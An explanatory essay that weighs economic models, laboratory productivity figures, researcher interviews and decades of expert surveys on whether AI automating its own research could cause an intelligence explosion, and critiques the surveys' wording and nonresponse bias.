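Estimates of both growth rates vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that efficiency triples each year in the main phase of training. In 2026 Ho put the figure at tenfold for the whole process of building a model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues put it at only 2.5-fold for the largest models. Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of λ/β for three subfields of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9.

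These ratios would be enough to answer the question only if AI did all the research. People still do much of it, so a more efficient AI adds less to research effort than the simple model assumes. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply λ/β by two more numbers, one for how much a gain in efficiency raises AI's capability and one for how much a gain in capability raises research effort. Progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1.

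They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points. If λ/β is 1, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort to keep up the pace, or raise it by roughly 15% for each point.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, although the feedback appears to be getting stronger. They describe the calculation as very rough and think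 the fourfold figure is probably too high.

The gap between 9% and 15% depends on which published estimate is used, and putting the others into the same formula gives very different thresholds. For estimates that cover only efficiency, the table assumes that research effort triples each year.

| Estimate | λ/β | Extra effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.8 | 18% |
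| Efficiency grows threefold a year (Ho and colleagues) | 1.0 | 15% |
| Ho and Whitfill, low estimate | 1.2 | 13% |
| Ho and Whitfill, high estimate | 1.9 | 8% |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year (Ho) | 2.1 | 7% |

If the gain was 9% per point, the last two rows imply that self-sustaining acceleration has already begun. But if AI only doubled productivity, the gain was about 4% per point, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration in any row. In METR's own 2026 survey, technical workers self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

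The 9% is also an average over more than a year. If, hypothetically, the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight of the 16 points, the recent return would be about 19% per point, above Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. They expect that the return has been rising. Their model helps identify which numbers matter, but those numbers are too uncertain to show which side of the threshold we are on.

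### Does scarce computing power break the loop?

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of models and the rest for experiments. Suppose a laboratory has enough staff and chips to run 1,000 experiments a day. If automated researchers made its staff a hundred times larger but it had the same chips, it could still run only 1,000. The new researchers would help only if they chose better experiments or found ways to run each one with less computing power.

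Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out how far researchers can replace chips. They compared how laboratories divided their spending as the relative prices of labour and computing changed, but the results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues interpret the evidence to mean that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that much. A small experiment may mislead researchers about what works in a large model, but researchers already use very small models to predict some things about large ones successfully.

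Gundlach and colleagues found another reason for doubt. Many past improvements in software brought larger gains in large models than in small ones, so they may have depended on growing computing power. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals

min(A, T) × T,

where T is the computing power used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to a million adds nothing more. A laboratory in this position would have plenty of good ideas that it couldn't use until it had more chips.

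An AI company could buy more computing power, because better AI brings in revenue and investment. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A shortage of computing power might therefore slow AI's self-improvement without stopping it. Even so, chip factories and data centres take years to build, and local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If AI progress could accelerate only as fast as companies could build these facilities, people would have much more time to react.

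Besides chips, steps that AI can't speed up could limit progress. Suppose a process has two steps that take 50 hours each, and AI makes the second a hundred times faster. The total falls from 100 hours to 50.5, and another hundredfold improvement saves less than half an hour. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, which ends unless AI learns to speed up the first step too. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, it will pick quickly until no apples are left on them.

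AI might also improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as speeding up a program, but slowly at everything else. Progress in mathematics and coding might then accelerate without a similar acceleration in medicine or manufacturing.

Economists can't settle these disputes without better data. AI companies don't publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems as researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the last of these. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both. The answers would only be opinions, but they would come from people who deal with the subject every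 day.

### The laboratories' own measures

Laboratories have begun to publish some figures on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives such figures and warns that full recursive self-improvement might raise the risk of people losing control of AI. The table collects measures from Chan and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues, and an OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) discusses.

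| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Approved code written by AI | From a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision | From 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August |
| Anthropic | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Up about eightfold from 2024 to mid-2026 |
| Anthropic | How often AI beats human researchers at research decisions | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 |
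| OpenAI | Share of research computing used to run AI for coding | Up 100-fold in the six months to July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Median researcher's daily spending on AI | From near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August |

OpenAI also reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

All of this is strong evidence that researchers at these companies now depend heavily on AI, but much weaker evidence about how much faster they make discoveries. Spending and computing power are inputs to research, and although lines of code are an output, a programmer who uses AI may write longer programs without achieving more.

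Even the 26% figure implies only a modest gain in speed. If AI did a fixed 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. It would go twice as fast at 50%, ten times as fast at 90% and a hundred times as fast at 99%. It therefore matters a great deal whether some tasks are hard to automate, because automating the last few per cent would change the pace much more than the early gains do. The share could also rise because AI takes on extra work that nobody would have given to a person.

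Outside studies have found smaller effects. A METR study in 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. Whitfill and colleagues reported in March 2026 that many AI-written fixes pass a popular coding test but are not good enough to merge into the program.

METR also tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that people had made the training 33 times as fast in 82 steps, an average of about 4% per step. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimate suggested that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work and cost about $2,500. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. The AI models started from a highly optimised version and could spend up to $10,000. So far, AI agents have made only small contributions. This test is closer than any count of lines of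 code to the measurement required for the feedback model, because it compares an improvement in AI training with its cost.

But the outside checks have weaknesses too. Outsiders usually test models already on sale, using small public tasks, while laboratory staff use newer models on real work. METR published the speedrun test in July 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-6. The median OpenAI researcher's spending rose from about $150 a day to about $600 in late July and August, and Willison guesses that staff gained access to GPT-6 then. Cunningham also led the speedrun test, so it and his economic calculation are not fully independent.

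In July 2025, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research. Its report describes some observers who see the growing use of AI in laboratories as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as an ordinary extension of earlier software tools. The first group can point to how quickly the share of automated work is rising, and the second can reply that nobody has yet shown a matching rise in the rate of discovery.

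### What 25 researchers told Field and colleagues

Researchers who build AI may know things that the published figures leave out, so several studies have collected their views. David Owen of Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers about which tasks make up AI research and when AI might do them. Jared Leibowich and colleagues asked five what would hold the research back if AI fully automated it. Field and colleagues, who summarise both studies, wanted to know more about risks and about what different organisations think.

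The interviewers invited 182 researchers and spoke to the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier laboratories, four had left one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or non-profits. The paper's term for them, "leading researchers", is generous for some of the group, since five of the nine academics were doctoral students.

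Twenty of the 25 interviewees ranked automated AI research among the most serious AI risks. The most common reasons were that it would make every other danger from AI arrive sooner (18 interviews) and that society would adapt too slowly (17). Concentration of power came up in only six interviews, although the paper's abstract lists it among the most common concerns.

Many researchers who worried about automated research also doubted that it would lead to explosive growth. Researchers gave technical reasons for doubt in 16 interviews, so at least 11 of the 20 people who ranked the risk highly must have done so. Limits on computing power came up in 11 interviews, and limits on data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student pointed out that even experts with decades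 of experience struggle to tell which ideas will be important.

Laboratory staff mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvements to existing methods. Academics were more divided, and several thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Still, at most five people in the whole sample left the risk out of the top rank, so at least four of the nine academics put it there.

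### Inside knowledge or self-selection?

Laboratory staff attributed the split to what they had seen. One former employee said that people inside the laboratories had watched earlier arguments against rapid progress prove false. Staff also said that they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement, with their leaders' encouragement. One academic, by contrast, said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". If this explanation is right, laboratory staff have better evidence than academics, who also have a social reason to ignore it.

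The other explanation is that people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a frontier laboratory, so we can infer little from their agreement about the evidence there. Sceptics in the study added that laboratories depend on investors and gain from exaggerating what AI can do. Academics have a professional reason to lean the other way, because they depend on reviewers, who tend to reward criticism.

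If laboratory staff changed their minds after joining, that would be evidence that self-selection alone doesn't explain their views. According to the Chinese financial journalist 董, in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, Hinton wrote in October 2026 that many frontier researchers have only recently come to believe that an intelligence explosion could happen soon. If so, many of them changed their minds after choosing their jobs. But this is one person's impression, and colleagues can persuade one another without new evidence.

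The four former laboratory employees have seen the inside of a company but no longer work there. They were divided about the path to automated research, although they should agree with current staff if first-hand evidence were decisive. Four people can't settle the question, and some may have left because they already had doubts, but a larger study of former staff would be a good way to separate the two explanations.

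At least one forecast from inside a laboratory has done well. A researcher there noted that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months, and thought that 40-hour tasks might be five doublings away, which would mean spring 2027. By April 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview could beat people on some research problems even when the people had 40 hours. These problems involved making a program perform better, which is where AI is strongest.

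The study has several weaknesses that make its percentages a poor guide to the whole field:

- The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program, which trains people to work on AI safety, paid for the research. Ten participants came through recommendations or contacts, including contacts from the programme.
- Seven came from a search for papers on subjects such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight from conference workshops, some of them on closely related work. People who choose this subject probably take it more seriously than others do.
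- Severin Field alone sorted the answers into themes, so nobody could check whether a second person would have sorted them in the same way.
- Anthropic's model Claude classified people's positions for the charts, including the one that compares how laboratory staff and academics see the path ahead.

The last problem may be the most serious for the comparison between groups. The example instructions to Claude in the paper include the type of organisation each person worked for. Claude could therefore have classed an ambiguous answer as sceptical because it came from an academic. Hiding the affiliations would have avoided this. The quotations still make it likely that the split is real, but the charts are weak evidence of its size.

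The definition of an intelligence explosion also caused some confusion. One version in the paper describes each round of improvement as faster than the last, "resulting in exponential growth". But in exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, as in the row of the first table where λ and β are both 0.5. If each round is faster, growth is faster than exponential. Some participants may have accepted or rejected one of these ideas while thinking of the other.

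### The September 2026 paper

The paper that Chan and colleagues published on 28 September 2026 has both academics and laboratory staff among its 22 authors. They include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, as well as Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

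The argument starts from the number of researchers. Frontier companies employ thousands, but if AI reached expert level and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one company's existing chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. With full automation, this workforce would grow 100-fold within months or years even if efficiency kept improving only at its present rate. The number of human researchers in America took seven decades to grow that much.

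The authors then go through the reasons why this might not lead to an explosion.

| Possible obstacle | Their judgement of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Ideas become harder to find | Probably not enough to prevent an explosion, on limited data |
| Experiments need computing power | Mixed |
| Training needs data | Varies by field; easier where AI can check its own attempts |
| Some tasks resist automation | Need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough, on indirect evidence |
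| Some steps take a long time | No direct evidence; a training run can last three months or more |

The first judgement rests on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of λ/β. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

This figure depends on more than the ratio. With β = 0.5 again and efficiency initially tripling each year, a λ/β of 1.9 makes progress ten times as fast after about two years, when AI software is about 170 times as efficient as at the start. If the ratio is 1.2, this takes more than eight years, and the software has to become ten billion times as efficient. λ and β probably would not stay the same over such a range. A larger β with the same ratio would shorten both times, and so would a sudden jump in research effort when automation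 is complete. The five weeks is better read as an illustration of what acceleration could mean than as a forecast.

Chan and colleagues say several times that the evidence is preliminary. They accept Cunningham and colleagues' finding that productivity gains have not reached the threshold, and add that gains from newer systems are "likely approaching" it. That goes a little further than Cunningham and colleagues, who say that the feedback seems to be strengthening and that they can't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but don't estimate how soon it might come.

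The two papers also draw on a small circle of economists. Whitfill co-wrote the estimates of λ/β, the study of computing power and the paper with Cunningham. Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek co-wrote the September paper and the model of automation that it cites, and Korinek lists both Anthropic and the University of Virginia as affiliations. These ties are normal in a young field and don't make the work wrong, but agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than agreement among separate teams would be.

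The senior laboratory figures who signed the paper can see internal data that outside economists can't, so their willingness to say that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously" is some evidence that the data don't contradict it. But their companies benefit if investors believe that AI will soon do its own research. Against that, the paper asks governments to supervise these companies, consider limits on how fast capabilities may grow and prepare ways to pause risky research. Such rules would burden the companies, although large firms can often bear regulation more easily than small rivals.

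Readers don't have to guess at motives if the companies release the data. Chan and colleagues want them to report how much of their research AI does, how quickly their software improves, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI researchers. With several years of those figures, economists outside the companies could estimate λ/β and repeat the threshold calculation. They would still need an experiment to measure how much research effort each new model adds, which only the laboratories can run on their newest systems.

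## What do surveys of researchers show about the spread of views?

Economists could measure the feedback in AI research if they had the laboratories' data. Without it, governments and journalists often ask researchers what they expect, and the answers vary widely. Field reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. A large survey can show how common each view is if the people who reply resemble the people who don't.

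### Surveys from 1972 to 2019

In 1972 Donald Michie, a founder of AI research in Britain, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. His report, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, appeared the following year. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level, and most chose 20 years, 50 years or more than 50 years. He also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the others substantial, and a few overwhelming.

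By January 2015, AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on when human-level AI would arrive. In one of them, *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (2011), Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI. Most expected human-level AI within a few decades. Some put the chance of a bad outcome for humanity below 20%, and others put it above 60%.

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four larger groups in 2012 and 2013 (Müller and Bostrom 2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*). They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents estimated when it would arrive and how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival. Assuming such a machine would exist, they also divided 100% probability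 among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "existential catastrophe".

| Group | Replies | 50% chance of human level (median) | Far beyond human within two years (median) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 10% | 18% |
| Conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 15% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 5% | 6% |
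| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 5% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 10% | 18% |

The often-quoted 18% depends heavily on who replied. Walsh pointed out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 came from the conferences on general AI. Giving the four groups equal weight would lower the mean to 14%, and the mean for the most cited authors alone was 8%.

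Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest series of surveys since then. For the first, in 2016, her team wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 researchers (21%) replied. The team defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had: unaided machines would have to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2061.

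Respondents then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of such machines. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) lists the median answers, which include 20% for "extremely good", 25% for good, 10% for bad and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

The 2016 survey also had two questions about an intelligence explosion. One described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development, so that technological progress becomes more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of the respondents (51%) gave this argument a better than 40% chance of being broadly correct, while about a quarter gave it 20% or less. The other was about the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every task within two years of reaching the human level. The median answer was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ran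 from 1% to 25%.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a similar 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the same two conferences. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. Some participants from 2016 answered again, and their combined date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076.

### Surveys from 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Grace's team repeated the survey at the same two conferences, and 738 people (about 17%) replied. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a forecast of a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059. The team also asked some respondents a new question, about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median answer was 5%. Others got a version about human inability to control future advanced AI systems,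 and their median was 10%.

The same year, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed natural language processing (NLP) researchers, who work on language technology, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* They analysed 327 replies, from about 5% of the people they wanted to reach. Of the respondents, 36% agreed it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed commented that they would have accepted a milder statement.

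For the 2023 survey, Grace's team wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. A third version of the extinction question now covered only the next 100 years. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

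Two other surveys came out in 2025. Cian O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London collected replies from more than 4,000 AI researchers. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a panel report that included a survey of 475 people but gave no response rate. In that survey, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general AI, and 70% opposed halting research on general AI until people could fully control it. The AAAI survey included no question about an intelligence explosion or extinction.

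AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio describes them in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team invited 19,874 researchers from the six venues and received 2,052 replies (10%), of which it analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents' combined forecast now gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. On the general extinction question, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. Respondents answered before AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies, so their answers don't reflect the strongest evidence for the first link in the chain.

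The most recent survey is by the news site Cybernews, which questioned 103 AI researchers in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% thought that recursive self-improvement with little human intervention already existed, 21% expected it within two years, and 3% thought it would never happen. Even with a random sample of this size, the 26% could be off by about 8 points either way, and people who choose to answer a news site's questions are unlikely to be a random sample.

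### The answers on explosion and extinction

| Asked in | Respondents | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intelligence explosion** | | | |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | Machines go far beyond humans within two years of reaching human level | Median 10% |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | The same, with "every task" in place of "most professions" | Median 10% |
| 2016, 2022, 2023 | AI Impacts | The argument for an explosion is broadly correct | 51%, 54% and 53% gave it more than a 40% chance |
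| 2026 | Cybernews | Self-improving AI poses a major risk to humanity within five years | 30% very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, 8% not at all |
| **Extinction or catastrophe** | | | |
| 1972 | Michie | Machines take over human affairs | About half "negligible", most others "substantial" |
| 2009 | Baum and colleagues | Bad outcome for humanity | From under 20% to over 60% |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom's four groups | Existential catastrophe, if human-level AI exists | Mean 18% |
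| 2016 | AI Impacts | "Extremely bad" outcome | Median 5% |
| 2019 | *Forecasting AI Progress* | "Extremely bad" outcome | Median 2% |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | Extremely bad outcome; extinction or disempowerment; the same through loss of control | Medians 5%, 5% and 10% |
| 2022 | Language-technology researchers | A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war is plausible | 36% agreed |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | The three 2022 questions, then extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | Medians 5%, 5%, 10% and 5% |
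| Published 2025 | University College London | Main concern about AI, in the respondent's own words | 3% named existential risk |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts | Extinction or disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| 2026 | Cybernews | AI catastrophe this century | Over 40% gave at least a 10% chance |

The two sets of answers about an explosion are compatible. Half of the researchers gave the argument for an explosion a decent chance of being right, while the typical researcher gave only a 10% chance to superhuman machines within two years. The argument is about technology advancing ten times as fast once AI does nearly all the research, but the two-year question is about machines becoming vastly better than people at everything. An expert may expect laboratories to speed up a great deal and still think surgery and plumbing will take longer.

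The 3% in the University College London survey is also consistent with the higher figures. Portfolio explains that a researcher can give extinction a real chance and still worry more about other things from day to day. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 shows the same pattern: 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI making false information easier to spread, but only 46% did in powerful AI with badly set goals.

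Cybernews's respondents also tended to worry more about people than about machines. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 38% named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28% named structural problems such as the concentration of power. The question about self-improving AI did not specify how the harm would happen, so some who found a major risk plausible may have been thinking of criminals or governments.

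### What changed over time

The expected date of high-level machine intelligence changed most. It was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The largest change, 12 years, came in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers revised their forecasts because of AI progress, which suggests that many had not expected it. Those who answered in both 2016 and 2019 had moved to later dates, which shows that opinion can shift in the wrong direction just before a period of rapid progress.

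The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety research higher priority also grew, from 48% in 2016 to 72% in December 2024. But they disagreed about slowing down. When asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, though the share in favour of a "much slower" pace had risen from 5% to 9%.

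Researchers' views on whether an intelligence explosion would follow high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, even though the date they expected for such intelligence moved 14 years earlier. Perhaps that is because they had seen striking new language models but no laboratory run by AI, so they had learned much more about when machines would match people than about what would happen afterward.

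### The mean and the median

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that in 2023 the median answer to the general extinction question was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%. A small group with very high answers can produce a gap like this. Suppose ten researchers answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 75%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%, because the three highest answers make up over four-fifths of the total.

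The median better describes a typical researcher. The mean may be more useful to a government that does not know which researchers to believe, because it gives equal weight to every answer, including those of the few who expect disaster. Its usefulness also depends on those few answering sincerely and carefully. Someone who changes their answer from 50% to 99% out of frustration raises the mean without changing the median.

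The median can also exaggerate a small change in opinion. In the latest survey it doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few choose 7% or 8%, so the median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% once slightly more than half of the respondents give 10% or higher. That share was 51% in December 2024, so a small change in opinion would have been enough to cause the jump.

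### The effect of wording

Grace's team also asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Both questions are about what is technically possible, not what employers will adopt. The two forecast dates should therefore be close, but they have been at least half a century apart in every survey.

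| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Different people answered the two questions, so the gap doesn't show that any one person gave inconsistent answers. But the questions were assigned at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. Even the smallest gap, 56 years, is about three times as large as the shift in the first date since 2016. News reports usually quote the date for tasks, and readers who see only that date will think AI researchers expect full automation soon.

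*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap between the 2023 forecasts for high-level machine intelligence and full automation as an example of how much wording matters. But it quotes the wrong definition of high-level machine intelligence, Müller and Bostrom's, which describes a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical person. That would be much easier to achieve than full automation, so a long gap would make sense. The definition given to the researchers covered every task, which makes their answers much harder to reconcile.

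The extinction questions have a similar problem. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet in both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was 10% in the group asked about loss of control and 5% in the group asked the general question. Psychologists have often found that people judge an event more likely when its description includes a cause, probably because they can picture it more easily. If that happened here, some researchers who answered 5% to the general question hadn't thought of every danger they would have taken seriously.

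Even so, medians of 5% and 10% are much closer together than dates 56 years apart. Everyone who finished the 2023 survey answered two different questions about outcomes as bad as extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace treats the similar results as a sign that the finding is robust.

Grace also discusses an experiment that produced a far bigger difference. The forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people who gave a percentage. A reduction that large would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million, so perhaps people who say 5% only mean "very unlikely". Grace replies that someone who believed in a tiny risk would round it to 0% or 1%, and that many researchers give 10%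 or more, which nobody would write for one in a million. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show that researchers have a stable number in mind, and the experiment suggests that some people do not.

The phrase "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" is also easy to overlook. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines in January 2024 that said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The respondents had given a probability for a broader set of outcomes, including one in which people survive but permanently lose power over their own affairs. Grace acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, and says there is some evidence that the share is low.

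### Who did not reply

If 15% of researchers reply to a survey and half of them see a serious risk, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the other 85% see one, to 92.5%, if all of them do. In a December 2024 survey, about 10% replied and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, so the true share giving that answer could be anywhere from roughly 5% to 95%.

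It is quite plausible that differences in who replies bias the results somewhat, even though nobody believes that the researchers who don't reply all think alike. In a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, a reader objected that unconcerned researchers may not have bothered to open the survey. For example, if 100 of 300 researchers see a serious risk, and 20% of them reply but only 10% of the other 200 do, the survey gets 20 answers from each group. Half of the respondents would then be worried, compared with a third of all the researchers.

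AI Impacts tried to prevent this kind of bias and to measure what remained of it:

- The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Respondents received about $50.
- About 95% of people who answered at least one question reached the end. If the topic of extinction had put many people off, more of them should have stopped when they came to it.
- In 2022 the team tried invitations with different logos, including that of MIRI, which is well known for its warnings about AI. Each combination got an 8–9% response before reminders.
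- The team looked up details about people who had not replied. Women were only 66% as likely to reply as researchers overall, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely.
- Among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

The last check is the most useful, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to answer a survey to promote their views on it. Another of Grace's figures supports its result. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had a particular interest in the subject, a group that should include nearly all the safety researchers. Even if those people gave the highest answers, leaving them out would lower the median only to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which was 5%, the same as the original median.

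But both checks compare only people who replied, so they miss any researcher who has thought about AI risk for years, considers it nonsense and deletes the email. In 2024 the team gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them wanted to avoid consequences they expected from the research, such as support for slowing AI down. An informal poll suggested that perhaps 10% of those who didn't reply had declined because of their opinions, though Grace doubts the share is that high.

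Non-response could easily have shifted the results by 10 or 20 percentage points, but it is much less likely to have produced all of the concern. If only 10% of researchers really gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, they would have needed to be about nine times as likely to reply as everyone else to make up 51% of respondents. An effect that strong should have been visible when the team changed the logos.

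Smaller changes over time are less certain, because the response rate has dropped with every survey, from 21% in 2016 to 10% in December 2024. Suppose 45% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance in one survey and 51% did so in the next. This increase could occur without anyone changing their mind if the response rate among worried researchers rose by about 27% relative to the rate among the rest. So the recent rise in the median may reflect a real change in views, a different mix of respondents or both.

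Other surveys have done less to deal with nonresponse bias. The University College London survey was about 50% larger than the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but Grace notes that only 4% of the people invited replied, and she found no report of attempts to measure the bias. Grace works on a competing survey, but the response rate is a matter of fact. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for differences between the people who answered and those who didn't.

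The AI Impacts surveys also miss some of the people who know most about automated AI research. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts told readers that frontier laboratories are probably underrepresented because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the surveys draw their invitees. That gap may grow, since 17 of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies and governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced research abilities for their own use.

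### Do safety researchers give different answers?

People who work on AI safety give higher estimates. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 (38%) replied. He asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research (median answer 20%), and how likely this was because AI systems had not done what the people who deployed them intended (median answer 30%). These questions cover more than extinction, so the figures are not directly comparable with the 5% from the AI Impacts surveys.

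Bensinger warns in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* that respondents who had followed a related online discussion may have anchored on numbers they saw there. They also knew that he considered the risk high, which may have influenced them. Even so, their answers were spread over most of the scale.

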